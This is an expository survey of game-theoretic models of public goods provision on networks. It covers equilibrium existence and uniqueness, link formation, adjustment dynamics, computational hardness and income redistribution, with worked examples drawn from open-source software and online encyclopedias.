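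Olson was mainly concerned with differences in stake. Suppose Ana values the shared resource twice as much as Ben, with benefits of 10k − k² and 5k − k²/2. If both have a constant cost of 2 per unit, Ana wants a total of 4 and Ben wants 3, so Ana supplies everything. If instead each has a cost of x², Ana contributes 2 and Ben contributes 1. Ana then gets two thirds of the benefit and works two thirds of the hours, so she is no longer exploited when work is measured in hours, but she still is when it is measured in cost, because she bears 4 of the 5 units.

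The result depends on how steeply costs rise. With a cost of x³, Ben does about 71% as much work as Ana, which is more than in proportion to his stake, but he bears only about 26% of the cost while receiving a third of the benefit. Whenever cost is a fixed power of effort above the first, the player with the smaller stake bears a smaller share of the cost than of the benefit. In this example, then, Olson's claim holds when costs rise this way if "burden" means cost, but not always if it means work.

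### When effort does harm

A negative entry in W means that one player's effort lowers another's gain. Suppose two teams promote rival file formats, and each unit of effort by one team reduces the other's gain by half a unit. With the benefit 10k − k² and the cost x², each team contributes about 3.33 in equilibrium, but the optimum is 2 each. Neither team takes account of the harm it does, so both do too much, and each gets a payoff of about 2.8 instead of 5. The model therefore predicts under-provision only when influences are helpful on balance.

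Harm also changes how players respond to each other. When one team increases its effort, its rival's gain falls. This raises the marginal benefit of the rival's own effort, so the rival does more too. Such efforts are strategic complements, the opposite of strategic substitutes. A single network can contain both.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Cheng and colleagues prove that their game has at least one Nash equilibrium for every choice of benefits, costs and influences that the model allows. They start with the case where each player's marginal cost rises at no less than some fixed rate. Each player then has exactly one best response to the others' efforts, and it changes continuously as those efforts change. Together, the best responses define a continuous map from lists of efforts to lists of efforts. Because every effort has a minimum and a maximum, the possible lists form a closed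 box. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from such a box to itself has at least one fixed point, which here is a list of efforts that the map leaves unchanged. Every player's effort in that list is her best response to the others' efforts, so the list is a Nash equilibrium.

If some costs are linear, a player may be indifferent among several efforts, and her best response may jump. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a small term βx² to each cost, so that the game has an equilibrium, and then let β shrink to zero. Since the efforts stay within the box, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a point. Payoffs vary continuously, so that point is an equilibrium of the original game.

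The caps on effort matter when players harm each other. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) gives an example without caps in which two players each want a gain of 1, and each unit of one player's effort reduces the other's gain by two units. A player's best response is therefore 1 plus twice her rival's effort. If one contributes 1, the other wants to contribute 3, then the first wants to contribute 7, and this escalation never reaches an equilibrium. With a cap, there is an equilibrium in which both players contribute the maximum. When all influences are positive, no cap is necessary because nobody wants to contribute more than she would alone.

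The theorem also relies on players being able to adjust their effort by small amounts. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) studies players who differ in their payoffs but can only choose yes or no. If one project wants to adopt a tool only when its rival does, and the rival wants to adopt it only when the project does not, no pair of choices suits both. The paper proves that large, sparse random networks almost surely have no equilibrium without randomised choices. It also shows that such an equilibrium exists if no link joins a player who wants to match her neighbours to one who wants to do the opposite. An equilibrium therefore exists under pure free-riding, where everyone wants to do the opposite of their neighbours.

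### Why there may be several equilibria

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with two players on the left and two on the right. Each player gains fully from both players on the opposite side and nothing from her partner on her own side, which makes this the circle of four from the model of identical players. Efforts range from 0 to 1. Suppose the two on the left contribute 1 each and the two on the right contribute nothing. This is an equilibrium if

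f′(1) ≥ c′(1) and f′(2) ≤ c′(0)

A player on the left has only her own unit, so by the first inequality she does not want to cut back. A player on the right receives two units, so by the second inequality even her first bit of effort would not raise her payoff. It is also an equilibrium for the players on the right to contribute while those on the left free-ride, for the same reason.

The benefit 10k − k² and the rising cost 6.5x + x²/2 meet both conditions, since 8 is more than 7.5 and 6 is less than 6.5. All four players contributing a half is also an equilibrium. Rising costs therefore do not by themselves rule out complete free-riding or determine who does it. But both conditions can hold at once only if the marginal cost rises over the whole range of effort by no more than the marginal benefit falls between a gain of 1 and a gain of 2. If the marginal cost rises by more than that, the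 one-sided equilibria disappear.

Quadratic functions make this precise. With a benefit of ak − bk² and a cost of c₀x²/2, the best response of a player who receives s from others is

x = (a − 2bs) / (2b + c₀)

or zero if that is negative. Each unit from others displaces δ = 1/(1 + c₀/2b) units of her own effort. The ratio c₀/2b compares how fast her marginal cost rises with how fast her marginal benefit falls. At a ratio of 0 her costs are constant and others' work displaces hers one for one, while at a ratio of 1 it displaces half as much.

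Rising costs have the same effect on behaviour as partial substitutes do in the model of Bramoullé and colleagues, so that model's condition on the lowest eigenvalue applies here too. The circle of four has a lowest eigenvalue of −2, so the equilibrium is unique when δ is below 1/2, which is equivalent to the ratio being above 1. In the example with three equilibria, the ratio is 1/2 and δ is 2/3, so the condition is not met.

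Naghizadeh and Liu show that when everyone contributes, the effect of a change in one player alternates in sign with each further link in the network. For example, if three players in a line each have the benefit 10k − k² and a cost of 3x², each unit from a neighbour reduces a player's own contribution by a quarter of a unit. If the player at one end becomes keener, so that alone she would contribute one unit more, she contributes about 1.07 more in the network. The middle player then contributes about 0.29 less, and the player at the far end, who now receives less from the middle player, contributes about 0.07 more.

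### What makes the equilibrium unique

If a game has several equilibria, the model cannot predict who will free-ride. Cheng and colleagues look for conditions under which there is only one equilibrium. Their main tool is a weaker version of the potential, a single function that all players in some games act as if they were maximising.

The two-player example with rising costs has an exact potential:

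P = 10k − k² − x₁² − 4x₂²

When either player changes her effort, P changes by exactly as much as her payoff. P has a single peak, at efforts of 2.22 and 0.56, so that is the only equilibrium. The sum of payoffs differs from P only in that it includes the shared benefit twice. Because P includes the benefit only once, equilibrium effort is too low to maximize that sum.

Most games with unequal players have no exact potential. In a near-potential game, each player's marginal payoff, after multiplication by a constant weight of her own, may differ from the slope of the potential, but the difference changes only slowly as efforts change. A table Σ records the limits: its entry σᵢⱼ is the fastest rate at which the difference for player i can change with player j's effort. Suppose the potential curves downwards at a rate of at least c in every direction. Cheng and colleagues prove that the equilibrium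 is unique if

c > σmax(Σ)

where σmax, the largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which the table can stretch a list of numbers. If players gradually move their efforts in whatever direction raises their own payoffs, at speeds proportional to the weights, play then also approaches the equilibrium exponentially fast.

This result follows from a 1965 theorem by the mathematician J. Ben Rosen, which *Networked Public Good Games* (Ghezzi, 2025) states in a form that is easy to check. The test takes a table of how each player's marginal payoff responds to each player's effort, multiplies each row by a positive weight, and adds the result to its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped). If the sum is negative definite, there is exactly one equilibrium. Negative definite means that any combination of changes in effort shifts marginal payoffs in a way that, on balance,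 opposes those changes.

For the two players with rising costs and equal weights, a change of ε₁ and ε₂ meets a total push of

−4ε₁² − 4ε₁ε₂ − 10ε₂²

which is negative for every change. With constant unit costs it would be −2(ε₁ + ε₂)², which is zero when ε₁ = −ε₂. Nothing then resists a shift of work from one player to the other, which is why two players with equal constant costs can divide the work in any way they like. Rising costs supply the missing resistance, because the player who takes on more work finds it more expensive.

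Cheng and colleagues derive three sufficient conditions for uniqueness by choosing three different potentials.

**Nearly independent players.** Here the potential is a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs, and the influences between players must be small relative to the curvature of their own payoffs. The equilibrium then lies close to the (weighted) welfare optimum, with little under-provision, but only because the players have little to share.

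The case of **nearly identical interests** requires every entry of W to be close to 1 and the players' benefit functions to be nearly the same after rescaling. The potential is one shared benefit minus everyone's costs, as in the two-player example, while welfare includes that benefit about n times. Free-riding can therefore be severe even though the equilibrium is unique.

As printed, the conditions of the theorem for this case are too weak to guarantee a unique equilibrium. They require curvature in each player's own payoff, which a benefit with diminishing returns provides even when unit costs are constant. Two identical players with a benefit of 10k − k² from total effort k and a unit cost of 2 meet all the conditions, yet any division of 4 units between them is an equilibrium. The proof assumes that a potential that curves in each player's effort separately also curves in every direction,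 but this one is flat when effort shifts from one player to the other. The proof works if the costs alone provide the curvature.

**An influence matrix near a positive definite one.** A symmetric matrix is positive definite if multiplying it on both sides by any list of numbers that aren't all zero gives a positive result. For a network of partial substitutes, this is the same as the condition on the lowest eigenvalue. If costs are linear, a symmetric, positive definite influence matrix W gives a potential with a single peak. Cheng and colleagues show that the equilibrium remains unique when W is only close to such a matrix, provided marginal costs rise slowly compared with how quickly benefits flatten.

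The last requirement is stricter than necessary. For two players who each gain half a unit from a unit of the other's effort, the theorem applies only if marginal cost rises less than half as fast as marginal benefit falls. But however fast costs rise, an extra unit of effort from one player reduces the other's by at most half a unit, so there is always exactly one equilibrium.

The conditions also cover different games. For ten identical players who share everything, the condition for nearly independent players requires c₀/2b to be above 89 when the weights are equal, while the corrected condition for identical interests is met by any ratio above zero.

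### One-way influence

Uniqueness is much easier to establish when influence never runs in a circle. Software often has this structure. For example, an application depends on a library, which depends on a more basic library, and the basic library depends on neither. Cheng and colleagues prove that a game with this structure and quadratic benefits and costs has a unique equilibrium. The player whom nobody else affects has one best effort. Given that effort, the next player has one best response, and so on up the chain.

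In a three-player example, Ben gains 0.8 units from each unit Ana contributes to her map library, and Chloe gains 0.5 units from each unit Ana or Ben contributes. Benefits flow only in these directions. With the benefit 10k − k² and the cost x², each player contributes 2.5 minus half of what she receives. Ana receives nothing from the others, so she contributes 2.5. Ben and Chloe each receive 2 units and contribute 1.5.

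| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| **Optimum** | 3.19 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 6.06 |

Nearly all of the shortfall is Ana's, because she ignores the benefit to both people who build on her work. Chloe does slightly too much, to make up for work that Ana could have done for all three, and total effort alone would not show this difference between them.

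The formal proof uses a different argument that also covers weak feedback. It measures each player's effort in its own units, which changes the numbers in W but not the game. Suitable units make all the one-way influences arbitrarily small, so the condition for a nearly positive definite matrix applies. The equilibrium therefore stays unique if the influences running back down the chain are small enough.

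### How demanding the conditions are

Cheng and colleagues apply their condition for nearly independent players to a random network in which each player benefits from any given other player with probability p₀/n. Everyone has the same quadratic benefit and cost. The equilibrium is unique with probability at least one half if

c₀/2b > 2p₀ + p₀² + √(n(8p₀ + 10p₀² + 4p₀³))

With 100 players and one expected link each, the right-hand side is 3 + √2200, or about 50. At that ratio, a player cuts their own effort by only about 0.02 units for each unit a neighbour contributes. The theorem thus guarantees a single equilibrium where players hardly react to each other, and so hardly free-ride. With 10,000 players, the required ratio rises to about 470, although the average player has no more links than before.

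Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the growth with √n comes from their method of proof. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which is general but crude, to bound the chance of an unusually well-connected player, and they expect that a power of log n would be enough.

A simpler test already gives a much lower figure. Because the functions are quadratic, best responses are linear, and Naghizadeh and Liu's results apply. One of them guarantees uniqueness if the displacement caused by one unit from every other player would add up to less than one unit for each player. In this network that means δ times the number of people from whom she benefits must be below 1, or

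c₀/2b > (the largest number of others from whom anyone benefits) − 1

Suppose there were two equilibria, and one player's effort differed the most between them. Her effort can differ only because the efforts reaching her differ. But those differences, multiplied by δ and added up, are smaller than the difference in her own effort, so there cannot be two equilibria.

In about 72% of networks with 100 players and one expected link each, nobody benefits from more than four others, so any ratio above 3 is enough. In about 95%, nobody benefits from more than five, so a ratio above 4 is enough. With 10,000 players, a ratio above 6 is enough in about nine networks out of ten. Marginal costs must still rise several times as fast as marginal benefits fall, but they may well do so for a volunteer with one free evening a week.

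### Whether the model is the first of its kind

Rébillé and Richefort (2015) had already studied networked public goods games with convex costs in *Networks of Many Public Goods with Non-Linear Best Replies*, although Cheng and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first such study. In the earlier model, contributors choose how much to give to each of several public goods, each with their own concave benefits, convex costs and weights on other people's contributions. With only one good, this is the model of Cheng and colleagues without negative influences. Like Cheng and colleagues, Rébillé and Richefort use Brouwer's theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists. Their equilibrium is unique if each person supports at most two goods and, for each good, her weights on others' contributions add up to less than 1.

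When there are several goods, one person's work on one project can lead another person to do more for a different project, which a single-good model can't capture. The more a contributor already works across all projects, the harder each extra hour is for her. When somebody else fixes bugs in one project, she does less there, so she may do more for another.

Rising costs have an even longer history in this literature. Rébillé and Richefort connect them with a budget that people divide between private and public goods, and cite Bramoullé and Kranton's 2007 paper as an example. In *On the private provision of public goods on networks*, Allouch (2015) proves the existence and uniqueness of equilibrium for general networks and best responses. People in his model divide their income between private and public goods, and each unit of private consumption they give up hurts more than the last. As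 Ghezzi summarises it, his uniqueness condition limits how the share of extra resources that people devote to the public good may vary. This means that one unit from neighbours must displace less than 1/|λmin| units of a player's own contribution. The condition extends the earlier eigenvalue condition to nonlinear best responses.

Naghizadeh and Liu assume constant unit costs, so their paper does not directly undercut the claim to be first. But they allow one-way links, unequal weights and negative influences. Their test for uniqueness uses a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and the rates at which players' efforts displace each other everywhere else. The equilibrium is unique for every possible set of targets if and only if this is a P-matrix, meaning that the determinant is positive for the whole matrix and for every smaller matrix left after deleting some players' rows and columns.

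For two players, the test is whether the product of the two rates is below 1. If each unit one player contributes displaces two of the other's, and each would contribute 1 alone, there are three equilibria. Either player contributes 1 and the other nothing, or both contribute 1/3. When influence runs only one way, all the determinants equal 1, so the equilibrium is unique. The test covers any game with linear best responses, so it also implies the theorem on one-way influence for quadratic costs that Cheng and colleagues published nine years later.

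The combination of general convex costs with both harmful and helpful influences remains new, as does the use of near-potential games to analyze them together. Cheng and colleagues also work out how small transfers between players would change their payoffs, which is relevant to remedies for under-provision.

### What the paper leaves out

Cheng and colleagues motivate the model with examples from GitHub, Wikipedia and peer review, but they do not estimate any part of it from data. Whether a real project has one equilibrium or several depends on the ratio of rising costs to flattening benefits, and they give no figure for that ratio in any group of contributors.

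Their players also adjust their efforts gradually, in whatever direction raises their payoffs at that moment, without looking ahead. A player cannot reward another for past work or threaten to stop if others stop. In a repeated game, such rewards and threats might sustain efforts that are not an equilibrium of a single round. Cheng and colleagues leave changing strategies and uncertainty to future research.

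They also do not measure or bound the welfare lost to free-riding at equilibrium. They do prove that an optimum exists and that gradual steps towards higher total welfare lead to it, because the sum of payoffs is concave and has no lower peaks. In the examples above, the equilibrium loses about 5% of the attainable sum of payoffs for two players with quadratic benefits and 40% for ten players with square-root benefits, so no single figure could hold for the whole model. Pandit and Kulkarni compare the welfare of different equilibria, but for identical players with constant costs.

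*A Network Approach to Public Goods*, by Golub and Matthew Elliott, provides a test for whether any loss exists when players are unequal. It represents the benefits that players can provide for each other as a weighted network. Each weight compares what a player gains from another's extra effort with the net cost to her of making extra effort herself. The paper shows that an outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could help one player without hurting another, when the network's largest eigenvalue is 1.

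Suppose the two players with rising costs contribute 2.5 and 0.625. At the current rates, another unit of effort costs either player 5 and brings her 3.75, a net cost of 1.25. A unit from the other player brings her 3.75 at no cost to her. Both weights are therefore 3.75/1.25 = 3. The largest eigenvalue is also 3, so both players would gain if each contributed a little more in return for the other doing the same. At the optimum of 2.86 and 0.71, both weights have fallen to 1 and no such exchange would benefit both players.

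## Theory: players who choose their links and adjust over time

So far the links between players have been fixed, but a programmer chooses which libraries to learn. Even a library that is free to use takes time to find and learn, and if that takes too long, she may as well write the code herself.

### Linking or contributing

Galeotti and Goyal (2010), in *The Law of the Few*, add this choice to the model of identical players with a constant unit cost c. Each player chooses an effort and a set of links. A link costs L to whoever sets it up, and it lets both players use each other's work. Player i's payoff is

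uᵢ = f(kᵢ) − cxᵢ − L × (number of links she sets up)

Suppose the benefit is 2√k and the unit cost is 1, so that each player's target is again a gain of 1, and a link costs 0.4. Chloe, who has no links yet, considers whether to rely on Ana:

| Ana's effort | Chloe's choice | Chloe's gain | Chloe's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Contribute 1, no link | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Link to Ana, contribute nothing | 1 | 1.6 |
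| 0.3 | Link to Ana, contribute 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | Link to Ana, contribute nothing | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The link pays only if Ana's work would cost Chloe more than 0.4 to do herself.

Galeotti and Goyal study strict equilibria, in which any player who changed her choice would be worse off. If one player forms a link to Ana, Ana must contribute more than L/c. They show that every other player then also wants a link with Ana, so all contributors are linked to each other. Each contributor therefore gains the total effort of the population. This gain always equals the target of 1, so total effort is 1 however many players there are. Players who contribute nothing reach the target by linking to every contributor.

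The result is a core-periphery network, in which the contributors in the core all link to each other and the free-riders in the periphery link only to the core. When a link costs 0.4, each core player must contribute more than 0.4, so the core has at most two members. A link cost of 0.3 allows three, and a cost between 0.5 and 1 allows only one. These limits do not depend on the size of the population, so the share of contributors approaches zero as the population grows. If a link costs more than 1, nobody links and everyone works alone.

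In the stable equilibrium on the fixed star with three leaves, the best-connected player free-rides on the leaves. When players choose their links, the best-connected players are instead the contributors, because nobody has a reason to link to someone who contributes nothing.

Choosing links does not cure under-provision. For ten players and a link cost of 0.4:

| | Total effort | Links | Sum of payoffs |
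|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone (not an equilibrium) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two suppliers (equilibrium) | 1 | 17 | 12.2 |
| One supplier (equilibrium) | 1 | 9 | 15.4 |
| One supplier (optimum) | 100 | 9 | 96.4 |

Players can also form too few links. With ten players, a star with one supplier yields more in total than working alone if a link costs less than 10, but players stop linking once a link costs more than 1.

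When players are identical, the model does not determine who becomes a supplier, but a small advantage is enough to settle it. Suppose one player's unit cost is 0.95 instead of 1, which raises her target to about 1.11. Galeotti and Goyal prove that in every strict equilibrium she is the only player others link to. If everyone also linked to a second player, that player would have access to all 1.11 units, more than her own target of 1, and would stop contributing. Either the low-cost player contributes everything, or the others contribute a little too. In a group of ten, that would be about 0.99 units from her and 0.01 from each of the others. A sole maintainer may therefore differ very little from the people who rely on her.

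If work also passes along chains of links without losing value, a player who contributes nothing can still be worth linking to. Suppose Ana and Ben contribute 0.5 each, and Chloe contributes nothing and links to both. Everyone else can then link to Chloe alone and receive the full unit for 0.4. Galeotti and Goyal call such a player a connector. Someone who maintains a list of good tutorials without writing any has a similar role.

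The result that only a few players supply the good depends on constant unit costs. If the first bit of effort cost almost nothing, as in some of the earlier examples with rising costs, even players on the periphery would contribute a little effort.

### Players with different means and tastes

In *Free Riding in Networks*, Kinateder and Merlino (2021) give each player a limited budget of time or money to divide between private consumption, the public good and links. Only the player who spends part of this budget on a link benefits from it.

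Suppose Ana has 10 free hours a week and Ben has 12. Each player's payoff is the hours of useful work available to them multiplied by the hours they keep for themselves. Working alone, each would contribute half their time.

| | Ana contributes | Ben contributes | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links are free | 2.67 | 4.67 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| A link takes 3 hours, Ana links to Ben | 0.5 | 6 | 42.3 | 36 |
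| A link takes 3 hours, Ben links to Ana | 5 | 2 | 25 | 49 |

When links are free, the player with more time contributes more, and both end up equally well off. When a link takes three hours, there are two equilibria. In one, Ana has less time than Ben but a higher payoff. In the other, she contributes more than Ben, and the gap between them is wide.

With more players, everyone prefers to link to the largest contributors. A player with many links therefore relies on everyone that a player with few links relies on, plus others. In large populations, free-riding reduces inequality if players start with similar budgets, because they can all afford the same links. If budgets are very unequal, free-riding increases inequality, because richer players can afford more links.

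Players may also differ in how much they value the resource. When links are all-or-nothing, the players who want the most do not always contribute the most, since someone with a modest need may do a little work to avoid paying for a whole link. In *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation*, Kinateder and Merlino (2022) therefore let players buy part of a link at a proportional price, much as a programmer might learn only some of a library's functions. In one of their examples, a full link costs 0.3 and the two largest suppliers contribute 0.35 each. A player with little interest in the resource would do 0.09 units of work on her own. A full link is not worth its price to her, but she can buy 35% of one for 0.105, so she stops contributing. With partial links, only players with the highest valuation can be in the core, and players who value the resource more contribute at least as much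 as those who value it less.

*Homophily and Specialization in Networks* (Allmis and Merlino, 2023) introduces a second public good, so players can disagree about what is worth producing. Suppose the goods are tutorials and technical reference pages, and a player gives weight t to tutorials and 1 − t to reference pages. If k units of either good give a benefit of 2√k before weighting, and each unit costs 1, she would produce t² units of tutorials and (1 − t)² units of reference pages on her own. A player who cares about only one good produces 1 unit in total, while a player who cares equally about both produces only 0.5, which makes her less attractive to link to.

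If any player forms a link, the equilibrium is one of two kinds. In an independent equilibrium, the large contributors link to no one, and the others link to them. In a collaborative equilibrium, exactly two large contributors with moderate tastes form a core, and at least one relies on the other for one of the goods. In both cases, the number of large contributors stays limited as the population grows. Lower linking costs do not always raise welfare, because a moderate contributor may stop contributing and rely on someone with extreme tastes, and other moderates then lose the mix of goods that suited them best.

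### Whether players reach an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if players have some way to reach it. In best-response dynamics, one player at a time looks at the others' current efforts and switches to her best response. When links are equally strong in both directions, this process generally converges because each change raises the game's potential function.

With one-way links, the adjustment may go on forever. *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2021) gives an example with the same structure as the earlier ring of developers, in which Ana uses Ben's library, Ben uses Chloe's and Chloe uses Ana's. Each wants a gain of 1, and at the start only Ana contributes.

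| Who revises | What she or he receives | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 from Chloe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana | 1 from Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 from Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 from Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana | 0 from Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 from Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After six revisions, the efforts return to their starting values. Play never reaches the equilibrium of 0.5 each, because the best response to 0 is 1 and to 1 is 0. With a benefit of 2√k and a unit cost of 1, the sum of payoffs averages about 3.9 over the cycle, compared with 4.5 in equilibrium.

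The cycle depends on players moving all the way to their best responses. If they revise in the same order but move only halfway each time, all three efforts are within 0.05 of the equilibrium after 18 revisions. Weaker links also stop the cycle. If each unit of a neighbour's work replaces only half a unit of one's own, successive revisions give efforts of 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, alternating above and below the equilibrium of 2/3 and halving the distance to it each time.

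Harmful influence can produce cycles too. Suppose a company repackages a volunteer project, and each unit of the company's activity generates bug reports that cancel two units of the volunteers' gain. The company gains half a unit from each unit of the volunteers' work. If the volunteers contribute 1 and the company 0, the company raises its contribution to 0.5. The volunteers respond by contributing 2, which satisfies the company, so it stops contributing. The volunteers then return to 1, and the cycle repeats.

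Bayer and colleagues prove convergence for two classes of directed networks. One consists of networks that become symmetric when players measure their efforts in suitable units. If Ana gains 0.2 from each hour of Ben's work and Ben gains 0.8 from each hour of hers, counting Ana's work in half-hours makes both influences 0.4. Such units exist if influence between any two players has the same sign in both directions and the product of the influences around every loop is the same clockwise and anticlockwise. Best-response dynamics then reach an equilibrium if nobody waits indefinitely for a turn and the number of equilibria is finite.

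In the other class, influences are weak. Weakness is measured using the influence matrix with its diagonal replaced by zeros and all minus signs dropped. Bayer and colleagues show that if every eigenvalue of this modified matrix is smaller than 1 in absolute value, play converges to the only equilibrium in whatever order players revise, even if they move only part of the way each time. In the ring of three, the eigenvalues have a maximum absolute value equal to the strength of the links, so the result covers any strength below 1. It also covers every network without loops, however strong its links, because all the eigenvalues are then zero.

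### How long it takes

Play that converges to equilibrium may still do so too slowly to matter. Misiak and Dziubiński study mutual links when one randomly chosen player revises at each step. They measure time in rounds, each with as many revisions as there are players. For two linked players, every revision that has an effect multiplies the distance from equilibrium by δ, the amount of a player's own work that one unit of the other player's work replaces. On average, about one of the two revisions in a round has an effect, because a player who revises twice in a row changes nothing the second time. The distance shrinks to 1% in about 7 rounds if δ is 0.5, but in about 460 if δ is 0.99. When δ is exactly 1, any division of the work is an equilibrium, and play settles almost at once.

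In larger networks, play can appear to have settled and then change completely. Suppose five players form a line and δ is 0.99. If the middle player is inactive, the two players on each side slowly approach efforts of about 0.503 each. The middle player may receive enough from her neighbours to stay inactive for a while, but she would eventually receive only 0.995, slightly less than she wants. She then starts to contribute, her neighbours cut back, and the line moves to an equilibrium in which only the first, third and fifth players contribute. Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. About 21% of their 10,000 simulated runs on this line converged slowly.

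One reshuffle of contributors can set off another. Misiak and Dziubiński prove that for any δ between about 0.62 and 1, and any waiting time, they can join many lines of five players into a network that takes at least that long on average to settle who contributes. Steady contributions over several months are therefore weak evidence that a group is in equilibrium.

Eigenvalues alone do not predict the speed. A star with four leaves has the same eigenvalues as a circle of four plus a fifth player without links. In simulations, play on the circle slows sharply when δ is near 0.5, but play on the star does not.

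### How hard an equilibrium is to find

Computer scientists ask whether any method, not just best-response dynamics, can find an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the network. Trying every combination of contributors is too slow, because each additional player doubles the number of combinations.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes". For example, a computer can quickly check whether a given list of contributors is an equilibrium by testing whether any player would want to change. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

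Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, study the best-shot game, in which players either contribute or don't and one contribution is enough, on networks where links can be one-way. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. Two players with a mutual link represent each variable. Exactly one of them must contribute, and which one does determines whether the variable is true or false. The part of the network representing each clause contains a one-way ring of three players, which has no pure equilibrium on its own. The ring can settle if a player outside it contributes to one of its members, but that player contributes only if the clause is true. The whole network therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some assignment of true and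 false satisfies every clause.

With mutual links and identical players, finding an equilibrium of the best-shot game is easy, because any maximal independent set gives one. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* shows that when players differ, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. The proof relates this problem to that of finding a large independent set. For example, a best-shot game might include a coordinator who is linked to everyone and contributes only if at least one but fewer than ten others do. If she contributed, everyone else would stop, and then she would stop too. She must therefore stay out, which requires at least ten contributors, no two of them neighbours. Deciding whether a network has such a group is hard in general when the required number can be large.

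The same paper gives quick methods for two kinds of network. If everyone has a link to everyone else, the method only needs to check each possible number of contributors. On a tree (a network without loops), each player can pass her neighbour a small table of her best responses, starting from the outermost players and working inwards.

When effort is divisible, Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium even with one-way links, but it does not provide a quick way to find one. PPAD is a class of search problems of this kind, in which a solution must exist but may be hard to find. One example involves an enormous collection of one-way paths, with a simple rule that gives the next and previous points from any point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find an end or another start. There must be one, but the path may be too long to follow. A problem is PPAD-hard if a quick method for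 solving it would give a quick method for every problem in the class.

Papadimitriou and Peng prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard on networks with one-way links when players add up their neighbours' efforts. The problem is still PPAD-hard if each effort only has to be close to a best response, within a margin that shrinks as the network grows. The model of Cheng and colleagues includes this game as a special case, so no fast algorithm can find an equilibrium in every case of their model unless all PPAD problems can be solved quickly.

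If players can only contribute or not, an equilibrium always exists when they may randomise. For example, in the one-way ring, if the job is worth 1 and costs 0.5, it is an equilibrium for each player to contribute with probability one half. Papadimitriou and Peng show that finding such an equilibrium in the best-shot game is also PPAD-hard, even if players may fall short of their best payoff by some small fixed amount. *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* (Do Dinh and Hollender, 2024) extends this result to every shortfall that does not make the problem trivial.

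### What hardness means for real communities

If volunteers following some simple rule always reached an equilibrium quickly, a computer could find one quickly by simulating them. PPAD-hardness therefore suggests that no simple adjustment rule works quickly on every one-way network. This conclusion is stronger than the failure of best-response dynamics on a ring because it also covers rules that nobody has proposed yet.

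A hardness result concerns the worst networks of each size, often ones built to encode a logic puzzle, and the links among contributors to a real encyclopedia may not resemble them. If software libraries depend on each other without loops, one pass from the most basic library to the last application finds the equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Peng also give a quick method for finding approximate equilibria in contribute-or-not games on networks that are nearly trees. For general networks with mutual links, *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* reports good experimental results from repeated best responses, though without a guarantee.

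A worst-case result also does not show that typical networks are easy. In *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games*, Pei, Cao and Zhang (2026) study a related game in which some players copy their neighbours, some do the opposite and some never change. They find that pure equilibria almost surely disappear in a broad class of large random networks.

A community can also keep working without an equilibrium. At least one developer in the one-way ring is always contributing, although each regularly stops and starts again. For such a group, average effort over time may be a better prediction than any single equilibrium.

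## Theory: remedies when nobody can be excluded

In equilibrium, players usually contribute too little. A planner who cannot exclude anyone from the resource can try moving money between players, subsidising some of them, or drawing up an agreement about who pays what.

### Moving income between contributors

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe donate to the running costs of an online encyclopedia. Each divides an income between donations and private spending, and each player's payoff is the total donated multiplied by the amount that player keeps. Each player then donates until the amount they keep equals the total donated. If Ana and Chloe have €12 each and Ben has €16, Ana and Chloe donate €2 each, Ben donates €6, and each of them keeps €10.

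Now a planner moves €2 from Ben to Ana. Ana donates €2 more, Ben donates €2 less, and the total is still €10. Everyone still keeps €10, so the transfer changes nothing the players care about. Peter Warr published this neutrality result in 1983, and *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended it. Redistribution doesn't change the supply of a public good if the same people contribute before and after.

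Allouch explains the result using a player's "social income", which is her own income plus everything she receives from others' contributions. Ben's social income is 16 + 4 = 20 before the transfer and 14 + 6 = 20 after it. The other two players' social incomes don't change either, so all three choose to consume the same as before. By the same argument, if a government taxes each donor €1 and gives the money to the encyclopedia, each donor gives €1 less.

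A transfer does change the total if it is large enough to stop someone contributing. If the planner takes €8 from Ben, who was donating only €6, Ben stops donating and the total rises to about €10.67. Neutrality also requires that donors care only about the total. Bervoets and Makihara, in *Public Goods in Networks: Comparative Statics Results*, cite James Andreoni's 1990 finding that neutrality fails if people value their own gift more than an equal gift from somebody else.

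The result also fails on networks, for a different reason. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each fund a local project, and the projects form a line with Ben's in the middle. Ben benefits from all three donations, but Ana and Chloe each benefit only from their own and Ben's.

| Donations | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone linked, before the transfer** | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| **Everyone linked, after the transfer** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
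| **Line, before the transfer** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
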